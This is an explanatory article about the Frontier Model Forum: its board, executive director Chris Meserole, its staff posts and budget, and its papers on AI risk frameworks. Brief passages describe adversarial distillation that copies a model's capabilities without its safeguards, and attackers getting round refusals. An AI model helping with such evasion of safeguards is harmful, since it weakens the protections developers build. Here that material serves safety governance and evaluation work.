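# The staff and workstreams of the Frontier Model Forum under Chris Meserole

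## The Forum, its board and its executive director

The Frontier Model Forum, often called FMF in its own documents, is a non-profit through which six large AI developers work together on the safety and security of their most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has directed it since October 2023. The Forum holds workshops for its members and outside experts, and publishes papers on how developers should test, secure and restrict powerful models.

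The Forum's staff are harder to identify than its work. Every entry in the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates*, a list of its announcements and papers from 2024, has the Forum's own name as its byline. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025, names the director and six board members but no other staff. The leadership is therefore the best-documented part of the organisation.

### Founding, mandates and members

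The four founders published one joint text on 26 July 2023. As it appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), it gave the new body four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with governments and others, and to support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. The current self-description, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, has three mandates:

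1. identify best practices for frontier AI safety and security, and support the development of standards;
2. advance the underlying science;
3. help companies, governments, academics and civil society to share what they know about the subject.

The fourth objective is now only a hope that safe systems will go on to meet society's needs. The research agenda has also narrowed. In 2023 the founders wanted the Forum to coordinate work on, among other things, mechanistic interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). Neither became a workstream, the Forum's word for a standing programme on one subject. The four workstreams in the annual report are AI-bio, AI-cyber, AI security and frontier AI frameworks. Frontier AI frameworks are developers' written plans for assessing and managing severe risks from their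 most advanced models. The Forum now concentrates on large risks to public safety, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

The Forum's definition of a frontier model, by contrast, has broadened. The 2023 text covered only models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Under a literal reading, a founder would stop being a frontier developer on the day a rival overtook it. For membership, the Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. If one firm releases the world's best model in January and another releases a somewhat weaker one in October, the October model can still qualify. It doesn't have to beat the January model, which has been out for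 only nine months, but it must beat those widely deployed for at least a year. The Forum says the breadth is intentional, to include more of the developers who could contribute.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a firm that meets the capability requirement must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it has safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and funding them for at least three years. When Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the Forum stated that both had to show a record of building safety measures into development. The membership has stayed at six since then; Meserole gave Congress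 the same six names in June 2026.

### Legal form and line of authority

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category for business leagues, such as trade associations and chambers of commerce, rather than for charities. Organisations in this category are free to lobby, but the Forum says it does not. This is its own policy, and it shapes how the Forum's director speaks in public. The Forum is funded by fees from its member firms, which provided $3 million in operating revenue in fiscal 2025.

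The member firms pay the fees and send representatives to an operating board. The board oversees the executive director, who leads the organisation. The annual report of December 2025 lists one board member for each firm.

| Member firm | Board member | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
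| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six, Baker, Larter, Sellitto and Zvyagina, have titles in policy or public affairs. Crampton's title is in responsible AI, and Foster's gives a field but no function. None of the titles mentions research or engineering. The technical knowledge in the Forum's papers must therefore come from its own staff or from the specialists whom member firms and outside institutions send to its workshops. The annual report does not state how the board votes or whether it approves papers before publication, so the board's role in any given paper is unknown.

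In July 2023 the founders also promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds and perspectives, and they repeated the promise in October. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still described a global advisory board of leaders from across the field as a future plan. The current version no longer includes that sentence, and the annual report lists no advisers. On paper, the only people above the executive director are employees of the companies whose practices the Forum writes about.

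### Meserole's career and brief

Before 2023, Meserole worked on the governance of technology, with an emphasis on security. At Brookings he directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, set up in 2018, and was a fellow in foreign policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he also did research in interpretable machine learning and computational social science, published and testified on AI-enabled surveillance and repression, and organised an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security that focused on safety and testing.

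The closest precedent for his present job is his work for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which large technology companies created to keep terrorist material off their platforms. Meserole co-led its group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism, which the biography describes as the first global group on the subject to draw on several sectors. He also belonged to the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and companies on violent extremist content online, and opened a session on algorithmic transparency at its 2022 summit. He had therefore already worked in a setting where competing firms cooperated on a shared safety problem, with governments and researchers taking part. His biographies show much less work on biosecurity or the security of model weights by 2023. *Chris Meserole*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists,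 gives his focus at the Forum as standards and best practices for safety and evaluation, particularly for models whose capabilities nobody has yet mapped.

The founders announced Meserole's appointment on 25 October 2023, together with a new AI Safety Fund for outside research. The announcement, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), lists his responsibilities as helping the Forum to advance safety research, identify best practices for frontier models, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support the use of AI on society's biggest challenges. These repeat the Forum's four objectives from July nearly word for word. As part of this agenda, the member firms had already agreed on a common definition of red teaming (structured probing of a system for harmful capabilities or outputs) and begun to design a process for telling one another about vulnerabilities.

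### What he has argued for

Since then he has spoken most consistently about the frontier AI framework. On 10 July 2025 he joined a panel at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025) includes a transcript, which is more reliable than the summary on the same page because the summary credits some of his remarks to another panellist, Brian Tse. Asked which form of governance showed most promise, Meserole pointed to the commitments that some 15 or 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to identify the risks they considered intolerable and to plan for managing them.

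Meserole argued that existing methods of risk management can, with some adaptation, handle many of the dangers of AI, but that some risks may appear suddenly and at extreme scale, when it is too late to act. For those risks, he said, developers need a way to look for the dangerous capability in advance. He saw growing agreement that this class includes biological risks, advanced cyber risks and the ability of AI to carry out research and development autonomously. He conceded that the frameworks were still experimental.

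Meserole asked for a formal standard for such frameworks, and wanted it soon, since he thought the comparable ISO standard for managing AI risk had taken four or five years. He also wanted a norm that every developer of the most powerful models publish its framework and report systematically on how it is carried out, so that the public can judge how far to trust the product. Tse, on the same stage, wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, including registration and licensing before release. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal said that self-regulation had mostly failed in social media. Meserole did not call for legislation. His proposal relies on publicity to keep firms honest, which works only if the reports contain enough information to embarrass a firm that falls short.

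In *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, which opens the December 2025 report, Meserole reviewed the year's achievements, including the Safety Fund's grants and the information-sharing agreement. He called the Forum's technical reports the "most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date" on putting frontier AI risk management into practice. He thanked experts and partners in industry, academia, civil society and government, without naming any of them.

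### The testimony of June 2026

Meserole made his fullest public statement on 4 June 2026, before the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws by itself, and had at first shared it only with selected organisations. He argued in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were impressive but followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody.

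He offered two kinds of evidence. The first was a forecast from early 2025, in which Govind Pimpale and three colleagues extrapolated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted a rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then reached 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection. The second was a series of software flaws found using AI. In the summer of 2024 an AI agent in a US government competition found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite. In the spring of 2025 researchers at Berkeley used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find 15 zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers. That summer the number found by Google's Big Sleep agent reached about 20.

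The evidence better supports a weaker claim than the one Meserole made. Agents had plainly been finding real flaws unaided for almost two years, and anyone following the field could have expected them to find more. It is less clear whether the size of the latest step was on trend. SWE-bench measures programming, not attack. The forecast was about seven points too high for the models of early 2026 and six too low for Mythos, and between the two the share of failed tasks fell from about 20% to 7%. The earlier counts of discoveries were 1, 15 and 20, and Meserole gave no comparable figure for 2026. Another witness, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the subcommittee that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities through Mythos, of which 6% had a fix. Such counts depend heavily on how much computing time and effort go into the search, so Cable's number does not refute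 the trend, but few people would have predicted 1,500 from the three earlier counts.

Meserole then argued that if experts saw the capabilities coming and policymakers did not, the fault lies in the flow of information between them. In the hearing transcript, which Hendrix published as *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), Meserole counted this as the third such surprise in three or four years, after GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

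He also warned about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, at industrial scale and against the owner's terms of service. The resulting model acquires the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. He told the members that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by four to six. He doubted that this change was unrelated to distillation but did not estimate how much of it distillation explains. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes him twice, both times on distillation, but omits his argument about the narrowing gap.

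Formally he asked Congress for nothing: he promised to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and cited the Forum's policy. In practice the testimony contains a list of priorities for policymakers:

- strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones, and favour actionable signals over volume;
- clarify what firms may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and when the government might have to disclose what they tell it in confidence;
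- get AI tools to defenders first, including the small water, health and local government operators with the thinnest protection;
- build on established security practice and standards, and limit what any one AI agent can reach;
- invest in harder and more realistic cyber evaluations, since models have nearly exhausted many of the public ones.

The antitrust point was the most concrete, and the one in which the member firms have the most direct interest. Meserole told the subcommittee that caution about antitrust law had made the Forum conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it at all. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked where in government the vetting of new models should sit, Meserole praised the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, but took no position on whether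 vetting should be voluntary or mandatory. He declined to discuss whether the United States needs a strategy for open-weight models, because the Forum deals with safety and security.

He advised that building on trusted relationships is a faster way to share information than "standing up new institutions from scratch". For standards, however, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that those three companies, all founders of the four-member Forum, plan to open a new body of their own by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body is modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf, and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.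 Much of that falls within the Forum's first mandate, and it is unclear how the two bodies would divide the work.

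## Staff posts and the people known to have held them

Public profiles identify two Forum staff members besides Meserole. Zaheed Kara was an AI safety manager who led the work on biology, and Laura Courchesne is the managing director. Most other posts were advertised, but their holders are not known. The advertisements show how the Forum meant to divide its work, and its accounts indicate the maximum number of people it could have employed.

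### The posts advertised in 2024 and early 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's first group of advertisements, online in late 2024 and early 2025, divided the work between two subject heads. *Head of AI Safety* covered safety evaluations, safety frameworks and all CBRN risks. *Head of AI Security* combined the AI security workstream, on how to develop and deploy frontier models securely, with the AI-cyber workstream, on how attackers may exploit such models in their operations. The Forum expected both heads to bring experts to a consensus on threat models, evaluations, thresholds and mitigations, to help shape its strategy, and to represent it independently to outsiders.

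The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Manager* and *AI Security Manager* describe two managers, one for each head, who would support the same workstreams as the heads. The managers would help with papers, review the research literature, compile surveys to circulate among experts, and sit in on interviews at member firms to record where safety practices agreed and differed. They would also do basic administration.

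The Frontier Model Forum's *Operations Manager* describes a post that isn't attached to any workstream. Its holder would run the budget process, accounting, recruitment, staff reviews and events, work with an outside consultant on personnel matters, and track companies' membership applications. They would also prepare agendas for board meetings and for separate meetings of the member firms' delegates, and help Meserole with his email and travel.

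| Post | Works with | Workstreams or duties | Known holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of AI Safety | Executive Director | Evaluations, frameworks, CBRN | None |
| AI Safety Manager | Head of AI Safety | Evaluations, frameworks, CBRN | Zaheed Kara |
| Head of AI Security | Executive Director | AI security, AI-cyber | None |
| AI Security Manager | Head of AI Security | AI security, AI-cyber | None |
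| Operations Manager | Executive Director | Finance, personnel, events, board meetings | None |
| Director of Programs (late 2025) | Presumably Executive Director | All workstreams | None |
| AI Biosecurity Manager (late 2025) | Director of Programs | AI-Bio, biological information-sharing | None |

The second column needs some care because the advertisements for heads and managers say "work with" and never "report to". For the managers, "work with" plainly refers to a superior, since they were to act on "high-level guidance". The heads were to work with the Executive Director to find opportunities for new guidelines. In an organisation this small they almost certainly reported to him, but the Forum did not put that in writing.

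### From two subject heads to one director

By late 2025 the Forum was advertising for a single Director of Programs for all the workstreams. The advertisement appeared on the same web page as the earlier one for Head of AI Safety, so the new post probably replaced the old one. The Forum's advertisement for an *AI Biosecurity Manager* dates from the same period. Its printed deadline is 15 January 2025, but this must be a mistake for 2026, because the duties include biological projects under the information-sharing agreement, which the member firms did not sign until March 2025.

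The Forum has not explained the change. One possible reason is that a single director could keep the thresholds in a frontier AI framework consistent. Under the old division, the Head of AI Safety would have sought agreement on thresholds for biological risk and the Head of AI Security on thresholds for cyberattacks, although a developer has to put both into the same framework and apply them to the same model. The Forum may also have failed to fill one of the head posts, or preferred to pay one senior salary instead of two.

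At the same time, the manager's job became more specialised. The Forum had preferred candidates for the earlier AI Safety Manager post to have a master's degree or advanced training in a scientific or technical field, or in computational social science. For the biosecurity post, it preferred graduate training in AI, biology or chemistry, experience of biological risk evaluations, and publications on the subject. The manager would deal with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, gene synthesis companies, and developers of biological design tools, and might write specifications for new evaluations. The post also covered chemical risks, but not the radiological and nuclear risks that the Head of AI Safety had been meant to cover.

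The Frontier Model Forum began managing the AI Safety Fund directly in 2025, after the fund's previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. None of the advertisements for heads and managers includes grant-making among the duties, and it is not known who does this work day to day.

On an early version of its careers page, the Frontier Model Forum said it expected to expand its team soon. By March 2026 the page listed no open roles. The Forum may have hired a Director of Programs and a biosecurity manager by then, or it may have withdrawn the posts.

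### Zaheed Kara

Zaheed Kara is the only person whose title matches an advertised post. According to his profile on the OECD's AI policy site, he was an AI safety manager who led the workstreams on AI-Bio and frontier AI safety frameworks and contributed to the work on safety evaluations. This was a bigger job than the one advertised, in which the manager supports the workstreams and the head manages them.

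The Forum may never have found a Head of AI Safety, or may have lost one, and left the manager in charge. Or a head could have kept the whole portfolio and given Kara two parts of it to lead. The first explanation is a little more likely because no head is known, but this is weak evidence, since the Forum publicises hardly any of its staff.

Kara's background is in policy. He had been a policy analyst in the Canadian government's AI Hub, a senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. His master's degree, according to GovAI's *Zaheed Kara*, is in global public policy and international organisations. Nothing in either profile suggests training in biology. This fits a post whose main work was to convene specialists and turn their views into agreed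 text, but much of the biological knowledge must have come from others. The Frontier Model Forum could draw on a working group of biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms, which met every two months.

Kara has since returned to GovAI as a research scholar, where he studies frontier AI frameworks. GovAI says he led the Forum's work on AI and biosecurity and on AI and nuclear security, which differs from the OECD's description of his job. The two accounts probably describe different periods, with the nuclear work probably coming late in his time there. Nuclear security was not among the four workstreams in the December 2025 annual report, but the Forum later added AI-Nuclear to the list on its website and published a research update on the subject on 30 January 2026.

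Neither profile gives the dates of his employment. The search for a biosecurity manager in late 2025 could equally mean that he was leaving or that he was staying and the Forum wanted a biologist to take over part of his job. He was responsible for AI-Bio, so he probably contributed to its papers from that period, but his role does not establish which ones he worked on.

### Laura Courchesne

Laura Courchesne has the most senior title known at the Forum after Meserole's. *Dr. Laura Courchesne*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists her as the Forum's managing director. CNAS, a Washington think tank, made her a national security fellow for 2026. She works with AI companies on biological, nuclear, cyber and security risks. She also oversees the Forum's information-sharing function, which includes threat intelligence (information about who is trying to attack or misuse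 AI systems and how).

Her earlier research was on armed conflict and the internet. As a Rhodes Scholar at Oxford, she earned a doctorate in international relations, studying how state militaries and armed groups use technology in war. According to Lawfare's page *Laura Courchesne*, she did fieldwork in Ukraine's Donbas region in 2018, and CNAS says her research in Ukraine dealt with Russian disinformation and cyber operations. She also studied how the Taliban used social media as they took over Afghanistan in 2021. She held research fellowships at Princeton and Stanford, then helped found the Centre for Artificial Intelligence, Data and Conflict. As its director, she developed AI tools for studying influence operations.

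Like Meserole, who had worked on violent extremism online, she had studied how hostile groups exploit technology before joining the Forum. That experience is directly relevant to threat intelligence, where analysts must infer from scattered signs who is behind an operation and what they want. She also knew Google, a Forum member, as an outside strategic adviser to Jigsaw, its unit that works on online threats.

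Her joining date is unknown. The CNAS profile shows only that she held the post in 2026. CISAC's *Laura Courchesne*, an undated profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists her as co-director of the conflict centre and does not mention the Forum, so it is probably older. Her absence from the annual report of December 2025 does not show that she joined later, because the report names no employee except Meserole. The member firms signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so she cannot have overseen exchanges under it before then, though she could have joined earlier in another role.

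It is also unclear how her post relates to that of Director of Programs. Her subjects include every workstream except frontier AI frameworks. She may have taken the advertised job with a more senior title, in which case the Forum has one senior manager below Meserole. If she was already managing director when the job was advertised, the Director of Programs would be a second senior post, perhaps under her.

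### Tax returns, papers and speakers

The other sources that might name staff give no additional names. The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, as republished on the website Siviq, names Meserole and five board members, one of whom had left in October 2023. It reports one employee. American non-profits take that figure from the calendar year that ends within their tax year, which in this case was 2023, when Meserole was the only employee. The Forum hired its first employee under him in March 2024.

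Later returns may be more useful, because the form requires a non-profit to name its five best-paid employees if they earn more than $100,000. Anyone who reached that level at the Forum in 2024 should appear in the return for the year to June 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists its issue briefs and technical reports by title and date, without authors. In its annual report, the Forum thanks ten panellists by name for an event on frontier AI frameworks, held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It describes them as experts, not employees, so they do not belong on a staff list.

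Meserole nearly always spoke for the Forum in public, whatever the subject. On 24 September 2024 he discussed shared safety practices in a session that appears in *AI Frontier Models and Voluntary Safety Standards* (2024), from BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for American industry. That November he joined a round table at the Paris Peace Forum on how far companies had kept their voluntary commitments on AI. He also spoke at Asia Tech x Singapore in May 2025.

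Meserole, not Kara, is also the known speaker on biosecurity. The programme of the École normale supérieure in Paris lists him for a two-hour session on 11 February 2025 about safety and security priorities for AI in the life sciences. He also gave the cybersecurity testimony of June 2026 and made the Forum's case for frontier AI frameworks in Geneva. No public appearance by a Head of AI Safety or a Head of AI Security is known, although the Forum had wanted both to represent it independently. If anyone held these posts, they could have done so in closed workshops.

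### How many people the budget could pay for

The Forum does not publish the size of its staff, but it can be estimated roughly from its tax return. In the year to June 2024 the Forum took in $2 million in membership dues and spent $1.03 million. Pay, payroll taxes and benefits came to $401,888, or 39% of spending. Legal fees and advertising made up another 36%, a share that would normally fall once a new organisation is set up.

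Meserole's salary is a large share of the estimated total. The return lists his pay as $88,172 for calendar 2023 and officers' pay as $288,172 for the year to June 2024. He was the only paid officer, and the difference of exactly $200,000 fits six months at a salary of $400,000 a year. With taxes and benefits at the return's rate of about 9%, he would cost the Forum roughly $440,000 a year.

All other employees together earned $80,833. None of them started before March 2024, so the sum covers at most four months and averages at least $20,000 a month, enough to pay one senior employee or two junior ones.

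The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024, which apparently covers the same twelve months as the tax return, and $3 million for fiscal 2025. The increase matches the growth in membership from four firms to six if each pays $500,000 a year, though the Forum does not publish its fee. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in fiscal 2024 and 61% in fiscal 2025, while administration fell from 42% to 35%. The rest went to development.

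The report does not give total spending for fiscal 2025, so the estimate below depends on assumptions about how much of its revenue the Forum spent, what share went on pay, and what an employee other than Meserole cost. The last assumption is a guess because the advertisements do not state salaries.

| Estimate for fiscal 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $2.0m | $2.5m | $3.0m |
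| Share spent on pay, taxes and benefits | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Left after Meserole's cost of $0.44m | $0.36m | $0.81m | $1.36m |
| Cost of each other employee | $200,000 | $180,000 | $160,000 |
| Staff, including Meserole | About 3 | 5 or 6 | 9 or 10 |

The Forum therefore probably had between three and ten employees in fiscal 2025, most likely five or six. The programme budget gives a separate upper limit. If the Forum spent all its revenue, the programme budget was 61% of that, or $1.83 million, which would pay for about eleven people at $160,000 each and leave nothing for workshops or travel.

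Filling the five posts in the first group of advertisements would have given the Forum a staff of six, including Meserole. It could probably have afforded this, so a shortage of money is not a good reason to assume that the posts without a known holder stayed empty.

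## How issue briefs and technical reports are written

The Forum's staff appear to organise and draft its papers, while specialists at the member firms supply much of the technical content. An issue brief sets out definitions or early shared practice on one question, usually in a few pages. A technical report explains at greater length how to carry out one part of a frontier AI framework. The papers show some of the steps in their production, but others appear only as duties in job advertisements.

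### From literature review to publication

A paper probably starts with a review of existing research, which was one of the AI Safety Manager's duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) combines public literature with input from safety experts at the member firms. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists its outside sources, including guidance from government testing bodies in Britain and the United States, a RAND working paper and two documents by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

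The manager was also supposed to compile surveys of experts and write memos for participants to read before working-group meetings. The Frontier Model Forum added that it might publish these memos on its website, so some issue briefs may have begun as memos. The job description suggests that surveys and memos fed into the published papers, but none of the papers on frameworks discussed below reports the results of a Forum survey or carries a note that it began as a memo.

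The evidence for interviews and workshops is better. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which opened the Forum's series on evaluation practice in July 2024, was based on interviews and workshops with safety experts from across the member firms. The Forum promised to include feedback from outside researchers "where possible". The order of events is less certain. The memos suggest that participants already had a text when they met, but staff could have held interviews before or after writing it.

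Some of the published texts contain traces of earlier drafts. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Forum calls two of its methods "bottleneck assessments" and "threat simulation assessments", but one passage uses "Targeted Bottleneck Assessments" and "Realistic Threat Simulation Assessments", which look like names from an earlier draft. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) contains three leftover links to a single Google Docs file, apparently where the text refers to other parts of the same report. Staff therefore almost certainly drafted it as an online document that several people could edit, although the links don't show who had access.

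On its web page *Safety Frameworks Workstream*, the Forum promised "careful review" before publication. The only detailed description of that review is in the Forum's job advertisement *Director of Programs*. The director was to coordinate several rounds of review with internal and external experts and keep terminology consistent across workstreams. The Forum advertised the post in late 2025, after it had published all four of the year's technical reports. The process described there may have been an existing routine or an improvement that the Forum wanted. It is also unclear whether the "internal" experts are the Forum's own employees or those of its member firms.

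After publication, the Forum invites comments by email. It does not say whether comments have led it to revise a report.

### Authorship

The Forum is the only author on record for the three issue briefs and four technical reports in the frameworks series. None of them names a writer or editor, and none has an acknowledgements section. The technical reports give a general email address for feedback. The only individuals named in the series are researchers whose published work the Forum cites, such as Koessler and Heim on thresholds.

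The Forum's website has an author archive under the name "chris", presumably Meserole's account. Its newest entries are news items, including his annual letter and an announcement of research grants, and all carry the Forum's name. The archive suggests who posted those pages, but it is poor evidence of who wrote them and no evidence about the technical reports. Zaheed Kara led the frameworks workstream at some point, so he is the most likely person to have managed the series, but no document confirms it.

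This anonymity matters most where the Forum describes what particular firms do. A reader cannot tell whether a passage about Google's framework came from a Google employee, an employee of a rival firm or a Forum staff member who had read the public document.

### Where evaluation science sat

The Frontier Model Forum had a workstream on safety evaluations, although its annual report of December 2025 does not list one. The Forum announced the workstream in its progress update of August 2024, along with three others on particular threat domains. It explained that some questions belong to a single domain, such as how to measure a system's understanding of synthetic biology protocols, while others are common to evaluations and frameworks in general. In December 2024, the Forum still described its taxonomy of pre-deployment evaluations as part of a broader workstream on evaluation practice.

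By April 2025 the Forum had listed the general evaluation papers on its Safety Frameworks page, along with its 2023 brief on red teaming. The annual report groups them the same way. The Forum seems to have merged the two subjects in early 2025 without announcing it.

The merger probably changed little for the staff, since the advertisements had already given evaluations and frameworks to the same head and manager. It also makes sense because developers following a framework use evaluation results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards.

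### The issue briefs of 2024 and early 2025

The frameworks series began on 8 November 2024 with the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. According to the Forum, a framework should have five components:

- risk identification, which covers at least CBRN weapons and cyberattacks;
- thresholds for capabilities or risks, with reasons for the choice;
- assessments of whether a model has reached a threshold;
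- mitigations, with a commitment to restrict development and public release if the safeguards are inadequate;
- governance, including internal compliance and a procedure for updating the framework.

The Forum presented this list as a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and recorded no broad consensus on adding further risks, such as increasingly autonomous systems. The structure was not new. In August 2024, METR had found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds and included commitments to evaluate models against them, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Forum cited METR's comparison in a footnote, and its brief added the joint endorsement of six competing firms.

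The Forum's taxonomy of 20 December 2024 defined terms for the assessments. It distinguished three methods: benchmarks, which are standardised tests; red teaming; and controlled trials with human participants. It also sorted evaluations by purpose. A maximal capability evaluation measures what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, and a safeguard evaluation measures which harmful abilities remain accessible afterwards. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people compared with other resources. If 30% of participants with a model complete a laboratory task and 20% of those with only a web search do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The Forum recommended basing maximal capability evaluations on a specific type of attacker rather than one with unlimited resources.

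The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published on 7 February 2025, compares four ways to decide when a model needs closer attention. Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but they miss small models with dangerous abilities. Risk thresholds set a limit on the probability and size of harm, as regulators do in aviation, but nobody can yet estimate those figures reliably for frontier AI. Capability thresholds identify dangerous abilities, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Outcome-based thresholds specify an intolerable result and are met if the model could uniquely enable it.

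The Forum favoured capability thresholds as a workable compromise and noted that they were already the most common type. It also called outcome-based thresholds promising, citing a Meta publication that was four days old. Nobody could have tested Meta's approach in practice in that time, though the Forum may have had good reasons for liking it.

The Forum held its Paris event on frameworks, "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches", that same month. The panellists were Joslyn Barnhart, Amanda Craig Deckard, Jonas Kgomo, Chris Painter, Yonadav Shavit, Esther Tetruashvily, Chloe Touzet, Christian Troncoso, Shane Witnov and Ashley Zlatinov. According to the Forum, they discussed the core components of frameworks, open questions about design and implementation, and steps towards aligning standards internationally. The annual report does not record what any of them argued.

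### The four technical reports

Two months later the Forum turned from what a framework should contain to how a developer should implement it. In its introduction to the technical reports, it wrote that developers increasingly agreed on the general structure of frameworks but still varied significantly in how they implemented them. It hoped that more uniform practice would let outsiders compare different firms' assurances. The four reports came out between 22 April and 4 August 2025 and total 80 pages. The second and third appeared twelve days apart, so the Forum must have worked on them at the same time.

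*Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways to test whether a model has a dangerous capability. A relative capability assessment compares the model with an earlier one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer already considers safe enough to release, it probably poses no greater biological risk. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that most attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. In a threat simulation assessment, novices might work through a safe imitation of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without it.

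Relative assessments take days and bottleneck assessments take up to a couple of weeks, while simulations may be too expensive to repeat for every model. The Forum advised developers to test versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, because attackers may find ways around its refusals. It also advised them to leave a margin for better prompting techniques that users discover after release. It reported that most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models.

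The Forum noted an important difference between frameworks but did not say which firms took which approach. Some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation. The Forum left for later work the question of how much capability should cause concern.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, published on 18 June 2025, addressed that question. The Forum reserved frameworks for risks that are credible, severe, either fast or irreversible, and greater with the model than with existing tools. It now saw an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Seven months earlier, it had found no broad agreement on autonomy. The consensus was still loose, since the Forum said only that each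 member's framework covered at least two of the three.

It then distinguished two thresholds. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without additional safeguards. A model that crosses it must meet an acceptable development or deployment threshold, which depends on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

This report also sets out disagreement among the Forum's members more clearly than any of its others. The firms had to choose what to compare a model's risk with. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, gives a stable standard but may put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. A marginal baseline counts only the risk a model adds to that of the tools already available, which permits "risk creep". Suppose ten models in succession each add 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and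 the limit for any one model is 5 points. No model breaches the limit, but together they add 20 points.

| Member firm | Approach to the baseline in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Measures uplift beyond public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | Uses a fixed 2023 baseline before mitigation, but may reconsider its required safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
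| Google | May make adoption of its protocols depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not already enable |
| Microsoft | Measures uplift beyond available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without comparable protection |

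Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to remain more cautious than the rival in question, and OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment. Even so, none of the six kept to a purely fixed standard. The Forum called the problem unresolved. As one possible approach, it suggested that firms commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. That would discourage a firm from adopting weaker safeguards than its competitors, but it would not help if safeguards were too weak across the whole industry.

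*Frontier Mitigations*, published on 30 June, groups protective measures into five types:

- capability limitation, such as removing dangerous material from the training data;
- behavioural alignment, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to appropriate goals when it acts autonomously;
- detection and intervention, such as automated filters that block harmful outputs;
- access control, which limits who can use a model and what the model itself can do;
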